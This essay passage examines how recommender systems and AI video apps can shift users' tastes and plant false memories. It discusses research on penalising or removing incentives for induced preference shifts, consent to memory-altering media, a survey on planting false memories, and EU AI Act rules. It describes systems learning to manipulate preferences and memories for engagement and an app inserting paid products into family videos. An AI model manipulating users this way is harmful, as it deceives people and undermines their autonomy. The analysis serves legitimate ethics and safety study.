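People can also come to want less because less is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed these adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that grapes he can't reach must be sour. If a video service drops its documentaries, a subscriber may complain for a month and then stop missing them. Her ratings recover, and if the change is judged by her final preferences, it did her no harm.

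People can adapt their preferences to the options they have left, so satisfaction is weak evidence that a system has served someone well, even if it never deceived her. But adapting isn't always bad. A runner with a ruined knee is lucky if she comes to love swimming. Whether adapting is bad seems to depend on who removed the option and why, which satisfaction ratings can't show.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes choosing between tastes by taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. If the initial taste has weight w and the shifted taste has weight 1 − w, A scores 6w + 2(1 − w) and B scores 4w + 9(1 − w). B scores higher whenever w is below 7/9, or about 78%. With equal weights, B scores 6.5 and A scores 4.

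The calculation makes the disagreement precise but doesn't determine what w should be. It also assumes that a 0.9 from one self means the same as a 0.9 from another. If Bob could strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000 to outweigh the preferences of the man he might become, the converted Bob could raise his rating too, and neither would have a reason to stop. When a system makes the choice, it can also influence the result, because the shifted taste exists only if the system shows B. A system that created intense enough tastes could make the calculation favor B in almost any such case.

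### Predicting and penalising changes of taste

If we can't say which changes in preferences are good, we could at least discourage large ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before a company releases a new recommender.

They first train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's preferences at each step, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender, the model predicts a choice, adds it to the user's history and repeats.

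Designers then compare the predicted changes with changes they consider safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. They score what the user chooses by her preferences at the time, her initial preferences and her preferences under the random recommender, and train the new recommender on the sum of the three scores.

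The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Without the penalty, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, but its choices scored only −0.08 when rated by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. Engagement fell by about 30%, a loss that the paper calls slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily.

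Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users. Training on the learned model's predictions worked almost as well, but the model's evaluations were too lenient. Using the random-recommender baseline, it scored the unpenalised system at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher overall, so it could be more useful for comparing recommenders than for certifying that one is safe.

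The penalty also applies to welcome changes. Few people would learn to love opera from random recommendations, so the method would penalize a service that taught them to. It might detect the hotel guest's new preference, but it couldn't identify a false memory as the cause.

### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes stopping a system from gaining reward through changes in a user's tastes, without penalising the changes themselves. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, as is the case with a user's preferences.

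Farquhar and colleagues begin with a causal diagram. A recommendation can lead to a click directly, because the user already likes the item, or indirectly, by changing her preferences and so her later clicks. Ordinary training rewards both routes, but their method rewards only the direct one. To score an action, they replace the user's later preferences with an estimate of what those would have been under some default action.

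In the ten-session example, this means scoring every session of B at 0.4, because the later scores of 0.9 come only from the changed taste. B then totals 4.0 and A totals 6.0, so the system shows A. But if a friend leads the user to love B, the system can then show it to her.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and gets a reward of 10. Their agent takes the long path for a reward of 1, but takes the short path if he is already in the river.

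They also tested the method in the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. It slowed the drift in simulated users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users became more interested in whatever they saw, so random recommendations may not be a neutral baseline for the penalty method either.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions. Memory looks less stable. The mother's app changed her memory of the party although nobody stood to gain from it. If designers treated the hotel guest's memory as delicate, his app would not be rewarded for the higher rating he gives a misremembered week. But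 it might still brighten his videos because people share bright videos more often, and the brighter videos would still change his memory.

A system's effects on preferences are also hard to measure. When a system acts over several steps, designers can't tell from experiments alone how much of its effect on clicks came from changing users' preferences, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

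### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than take preference satisfaction as its general goal. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on those standards. For a narrow tool, the standards might be criteria for doing one task well. For a general assistant, they would describe what a good assistant does, including when the user's preferences change or conflict.

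This could explain the different verdicts on Bob and Diana. People who sign up with a personal trainer expect it to push them, while people who open a news feed don't expect it to convert them. A music teacher is supposed to change her students' tastes, but a reasonable norm for someone who keeps a family's photographs would be to preserve the originals and show which copies have been edited. That norm would protect the mother without anyone having to decide whether she should prefer the sunny clip.

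The proposal is a philosophical argument that has not been tested experimentally, and "a good assistant" is much harder to turn into a training signal than a click. Companies would also have a strong interest in defining their products' roles in their own favor. Norms change too, partly because of the technology they govern. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that common training methods fix a model's standards when developers collect their data, while users and the world keep changing.

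Kanwal and Tran's more recent proposal combines several of these ideas. A system would try to improve a person's well-being over time, but only within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She must broadly endorse the result by the preferences she ends up with.
- Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- The factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
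- When her preferences are uncertain, it should keep her options open.

Only the limit on factual errors, one of the five, deals directly with the hotel case. The guest endorses the result, and his preferences may have moved very little, but he now has a false belief about the weather. But the limit only forbids making such errors worse, so a system could keep profiting from a false memory he already had. Checking whether a system obeys the limit would also require a reliable record of what happened. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the framework, and they concede that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when someone is already addicted.

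### Judging how the change came about

Most of these standards judge a change by where it leaves the person. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves someone better off by her own later judgement. Pettigrew objects that manipulation could produce that judgement, and wants her to approve both before and after the nudge. The hotel guest could pass even Pettigrew's test, since before the trip he might have liked the idea of finding a hotel he loved.

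An alternative is to ask whether he would endorse how the change happened if he knew all the facts. He would learn that it rained for most of the week, and that the app brightened his videos because this raised its ratings. He would lose his reason for going back and would probably be annoyed. The opera lover might learn that the service played her arias because opera fans cancel less often. She might dislike the motive, but the music is still what she thought it was.

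This test handles false memories better than asking the guest only whether he likes the hotel, because he would answer that question from the memory the app gave him.

However, it still requires someone to choose between Bob's values before and after the conversion, because facts can expose a false belief but can't settle which values are better. The converted Bob might be grateful even if he were told exactly how the system converted him. He would refuse if asked beforehand, but people also refuse things they would later be glad of.

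The test may also be too strict. Many people started listening to opera out of snobbery, or like a song because a shop played it all summer, and might be embarrassed to learn why. Few tastes would pass if they needed a respectable origin. A bad origin also doesn't always spoil a taste. A student who tries asparagus because of a false memory of having loved it, and finds that she really does enjoy it, may resent the lie and still keep eating asparagus. Her objection is a reason to stop lying to people, but not to change her diet back.

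It is also hard to find out what people would endorse. Someone who has just learned the truth isn't a neutral judge, because a mental image or feeling can remain after a correction. If a company trained its system to maximise predicted endorsement, the system could score higher by changing what people endorse, which would recreate the original problem.

The test therefore seems more useful as a veto than as a goal. A company could tell a random sample of users exactly what its app had changed about them, and withdraw any feature that most of them objected to. The company would have to keep their answers out of the training data so that the system couldn't learn to win users' approval.

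## Consent to experiences that change memory and taste

If a company tells users only afterwards what its app has changed, some will already have memories or tastes they never agreed to. Asking first would be fairer, but people need to know what they are agreeing to and be able to change their minds later, and an experience that alters memory or taste can interfere with both.

In medicine and research, valid consent usually has five conditions. The person must receive the relevant information (disclosure), grasp it (understanding), choose without undue pressure (voluntariness), be able to make such a decision (capacity) and be free to stop later (withdrawal).

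### Disclosure

A company that generates videos of people's own lives can't tell users how many of them will come to remember the scenes as real, because nobody has run that experiment. It could still tell them that edited pictures distort some people's memories, that rewatching probably increases the risk, and that nobody knows by how much. An unknown risk doesn't rule out consent, since volunteers in early drug trials accept similar uncertainty.

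Timing is a harder problem because a user may forget the disclosure long before she forgets the clip. The company would have to repeat the disclosure whenever it shows the clip, for instance by displaying the original beside it.

If a technique depends on deception, full disclosure may stop it from working. A patient who knows that her therapist is about to invent a childhood memory has little reason to believe it. She could instead agree in advance to some unspecified deception, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. But those patients know they will get either the drug or a placebo, while she wouldn't know which of her memories to doubt.

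### Understanding

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't learn any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. People often choose by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would value it. Someone without children can't imagine what having her own child will be like, and she may value different things once she is a parent. If Paul is right, no amount of reading would let her choose this way, and a person who agrees to an experience that will reshape her tastes is in the same position.

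One reply is that consent has never required people to know what an experience will be like. Patients consent to a first heart operation after hearing about the risks and other patients' outcomes. Paul herself suggests that people can reasonably choose an experience to discover who they will become. Most edits are also far too small to transform anyone.

False memories don't fit Paul's argument well, because having one feels like remembering, which isn't a new kind of experience. But the reply to Paul also works less well for them. Unlike new parents, who know they have become parents and can tell others about it, people with a false memory usually don't know they have one, so they can't warn anyone. Their satisfied reviews of an app are therefore poor evidence that it is harmless.

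### Voluntariness, capacity and withdrawal

Some phone software removes bystanders from photographs without asking. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that such edits could later mislead a witness to a crime. The witness never chose the edit, so she can't have consented to it.

A system can also influence the taste behind a person's answer. After several summers of bright clips, the mother may gladly agree to more brightening. She means it, but her answer doesn't show that she would have agreed at the start. The company should therefore ask her before it brightens any clips, and leave the feature off until she answers.

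A person's capacity to consent can vary from week to week. A man who has just lost his wife may order a video of her that he would refuse a month later. This worry is realistic because Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that TikTok users already animate photographs of dead relatives. A short waiting period would be a small burden.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. Deleting a clip doesn't delete the user's memory of it, and even a careful debriefing can leave images behind. She may also not want to withdraw, because she has forgotten the edit or come to like its result. When she orders the edit, the app could offer to show her the original once a year. She could later cancel these reminders, but she would at least know that there was an edit.

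### A happier version of a bad day

Suppose it rained at a woman's wedding, and her brother left after an argument. A year later she asks an app to edit the wedding video so that the sun shines and her brother dances. Nobody has pressured her, she knows the new video will be false, and she keeps the original. Her consent is about as good as consent to such an edit can be.

The edit that adds sunshine will do little harm even if she comes to remember it. The edit that adds dancing could do more harm, because if she forgets the row she may not understand why her brother is still distant. Her consent covers only the risk to herself. Her brother didn't agree to a new version of his behaviour, and her children may one day watch the video as a record of the day. An app could reasonably make both edits, but it should keep the original attached and give a clearer warning about the dancing.

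### Changing what a memory means

Therapists already openly help people revise distressing memories. In imagery rescripting, a man who was bullied at school might picture his adult self walking into the playground and sending the bullies away. He knows this never happened, but he may come to see the bullying as something an adult should have stopped rather than as proof that he was weak. A therapist could show him the scene in a headset. He could give valid consent if the therapist explained that the scene was invented and that parts of it might later seem real.

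That risk is probably higher with a headset than with imagination alone, because he wouldn't remember making an effort to imagine the scene. The therapist could reduce it by first writing down the patient's own account. This would matter even more if the patient might have to testify. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* (Nash, Berkowitz and Roche, 2016) notes that using drugs to dampen memories of a crime could amount to contaminating evidence, and an invented detail could do more damage than a weakened emotion.

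A therapist who falsely told him that a teacher had stepped in might also make him feel better, but this would deceive him about the facts. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether each would still help him if he learned exactly what had happened. The rescripted scene would, because he knew the truth throughout, but the story about the teacher probably wouldn't.

A highlights video of a miserable holiday may contain only genuine shots of people smiling and still give a false impression of the week. It becomes deceptive if its maker expects viewers to take those shots as typical. *Manipulating Memories* (Robillard and Illes, 2016) calls for an ethics framework specifically for memory manipulation, and that framework would need a rule for unclear cases like this one.

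### A product in the family video

Suppose the mother asks her app to generate a video of a picnic the family never had. A drinks company pays the app's maker to put its lemonade on the blanket. She agreed to an invented picnic, but not to an advertisement. If she later remembers her children loving that lemonade, she may buy it for a reason the company made up.

Requarth imagines a more troubling version, in which a 17-year-old girl has used a video app for months. The app knows she has been looking at prom dresses, and it shows her a clip of herself in her bedroom, looking slightly better than usual in a dress she can't quite afford. She can buy the dress through the clip. She comes to feel that every real morning is an off day. Her age weakens her capacity to consent, and an app that knows her insecurities can pressure her without her noticing.

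Requarth doesn't report that any company has paid to appear in users' family videos. But the popcorn experiment, in which a vivid advertisement led students to believe they had tried a product, gives some reason to take the idea seriously. For consent to be valid, the app would have to ask users separately whether they allow these paid appearances, and most people would probably refuse.

### A child in a headset

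Young children can't give valid consent, so a parent decides for them. This usually protects children, partly because parents know what really happened to them and can correct their mistaken memories. The protection is weaker if the parent helped make the virtual scene, just as a relative's word made the false story of being lost in a mall easier to believe.

Children also can't usefully withdraw consent. A girl who watches herself swim with whales at seven, as some children did in the headset study, may not question the memory until she is an adult, and by then her parents may have forgotten the app.

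Obvious fantasy, such as riding a dragon, seems fairly safe because the child will eventually learn that dragons don't exist. Realistic scenes of her own family are riskier, since nothing she learns later will rule them out. Parents who use such scenes should at least keep a list of them that she can read when she is older.

### People in someone else's memories

People can appear in someone else's generated memory without watching the video. Elena Piech, the Sora user who could picture the layout of an invented city, considered making clips of herself with her partner, who was away for two months. Requarth reports that she decided against it because she would have been building up shared experiences her partner had never seen.

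Sora allowed users to give friends permission to use their likeness, but someone who agrees to appear in a friend's videos hasn't agreed to everything the videos show. Suppose a woman makes a clip in which her uncle offers to pay for her degree. If she comes to remember the offer as real, he will have to explain that he never made it. Rules that require only the user's consent leave him out. He should have a say over scenes that show him saying or doing something important, even if he has allowed his niece to use his face.

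### What the public thinks

Nash and colleagues asked 758 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine being morbidly obese and seeing a therapist. In the scenario, the therapy helps them start losing weight. Months later, the therapist reveals that the therapy relied on planting false memories of either loving healthy food or getting sick from unhealthy food.

Participants rated whether planting memories would be acceptable on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.9 for use on themselves and 3.8 for use on other people. Ratings of how moral and how ethical it was averaged about 3.5. Opinions were sharply divided, with the lowest answer the most common on every question but a sizeable minority choosing the highest. Participants were slightly more favourable if the planted memories were pleasant. Reading about the social costs of obesity made no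 reliable difference to their answers.

A second study asked 240 people to explain their views. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason against | Share | Reason in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could have harmful consequences | 37% | The benefit justifies the method | 36% |
| The benefit doesn't justify the method | 32% | It adds a treatment option | 6% |
| People could abuse it | 14% | Some people need the help | 6% |
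| The patient didn't consent | 10% | It does no harm | 5% |
| It might not work | 8% | It is no worse than other treatments | 5% |
| Better treatments exist | 7% | | |
| It takes away free will | 3% | | |

Only 10% of respondents objected to the lack of consent, but 23% said that informed consent would make the therapy more acceptable. Another 16% wanted professional oversight. If the therapist never revealed the deception, 23% found the therapy less acceptable and 7% found it more acceptable, some because the truth might undo the benefit. If a parent or teacher planted the memories, 28% found it less acceptable and 4% found it more acceptable.

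Nash and colleagues conclude that most participants found the idea horrific or sinister. The participants' ratings don't support this. The median answer to all four questions in the first study was 4, the middle of the scale, so at most half of participants answered on the negative side. However, the hypothetical therapy worked much better than the real food suggestions, which changed people's tastes only slightly. People might be less willing to accept deception for such a small effect.

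### Health, truth and autonomy

Supporters of beneficial false memories can point out that everyone misremembers, so a mistake that helps someone eat better may seem preferable to a random one. Nash and colleagues quote Sher, who wanted researchers to explore implanting "good" memories in psychotherapy under strict ethical and legal control.

Unlike ordinary memory mistakes, a planted memory lets a therapist or company influence a person's choices without the person noticing. It can also cause unexpected harm. For example, a woman with a planted memory of getting ill from eggs might tell a doctor that she is allergic to them.

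Telling people that the memory is false might avoid this objection. Nash and colleagues mention trials in which patients improved even though they knew they were taking a placebo, and wonder whether false-memory therapy could also work without deception. This seems unlikely for the food suggestions, because their effect appears to depend on people believing that the event happened, and people can't easily believe in an illness they know they never had.

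The opposing case is based on truth and autonomy. Childress, whom Nash and colleagues also quote, argues that creating false memories "violates respect for persons, their dignity, and their autonomy", however useful it may be. People use their memories as reasons for what they do, so a person who acts on a memory someone else invented may be carrying out that person's plan while believing it is her own. This is a good objection to deception even if the resulting choice benefits her.

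The objection based on autonomy is weaker when a person asks for the change. A man who asks for a kinder memory of his dead father is using his autonomy, so overruling him to protect it would be odd. People may also value having such a choice without wanting to use it. In an earlier study that Nash and colleagues describe, 54% of people said they would want the option of a memory-dampening drug after a violent crime, but only 18% said they would take it.

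On balance, adults should be free to revise their own memories openly, provided they keep the originals and don't mislead others who depend on what they remember. The evidence for health benefits is much too weak to justify deceiving the adults themselves.

### EU law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates these technologies mainly through Article 5, which bans certain practices, and Article 50, which requires transparency. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both articles in July. The following provisions all apply as of early December 2026.

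| Provision | What it requires or bans | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Bans harmful manipulation and deception | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Chatbots must be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Companies must make AI-generated media detectable by software | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
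| Article 50(4) | Professional users must visibly label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| New part of Article 5 | Bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, if this is the system's purpose or it lacks adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |

The new ban on intimate images is the only one of these provisions that depends on the consent of the person depicted. It wouldn't help the uncle whose niece remembers a promise he never made.

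Article 50 also leaves out much of what happens in families. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people who make deepfakes of members of their own household for private use don't have to label them. The company that supplies the software must still mark the files, but only in a form that software can read.

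The Commission also says adjusting the lighting or removing a passer-by may be too minor to turn a picture into a deepfake. This is sensible for preventing fraud, but it means the sunny birthday clip would probably need no visible label even if a professional had made it.

When Article 50(4) does apply, viewers must be able to see or hear the label by the time they first encounter the deepfake. A notice hidden in the terms of use isn't enough. For children, the Commission recommends simple notices given gradually. It also stresses that labelling a deepfake doesn't make an unlawful use of it legal.

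### Would the manipulation ban cover the lemonade?

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique also distorts people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a case must meet all of these conditions to fall under the ban.

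| Condition | Paid lemonade in the generated picnic | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | The app generates the video | Yes |
| The technique is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | The app hides the payment and makes the lemonade look like the family's own choice | Probably |
| It aims to distort behaviour, or has that effect, by impairing an informed decision | The mother may mistake an advertisement for her own experience | Possibly |
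| It leads to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made | She buys the lemonade because of the video | Hard to prove for one person |
| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | She spends a few euros | Almost certainly not |

A regulator could investigate the fourth condition by comparing purchases between users randomly assigned to see the lemonade and those assigned not to. The app company may already have run this test to show advertisers that their money was well spent. A difference between the groups would be evidence that the placement worked, though it wouldn't show whether a false memory was the reason.

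The company could breach Article 5(1)(a) even if nobody had planned to manipulate users, because the article covers effects as well as aims. The 2025 guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback.

The harm condition is the main obstacle. It would be easier to meet if the video promoted gambling to an addict or an expensive loan to someone in debt, or if clips like the one Requarth imagines damaged a teenager's mental health. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, ordinary lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself. The recitals also protect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's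 explicit consent, so the bans are unlikely to apply to the therapist who openly uses simulated scenes.

European consumer law fits the lemonade better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 doesn't require significant harm. It forbids businesses from hiding the commercial purpose of what they show consumers if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase she wouldn't otherwise make. To comply, the app would need to tell the mother that someone paid for the lemonade. An AI label wouldn't be enough, because it would tell her only that the picnic is generated, which she already knows. If the app clearly discloses the payment, the placement may well be legal, although she could remember the lemonade long after forgetting the notice.
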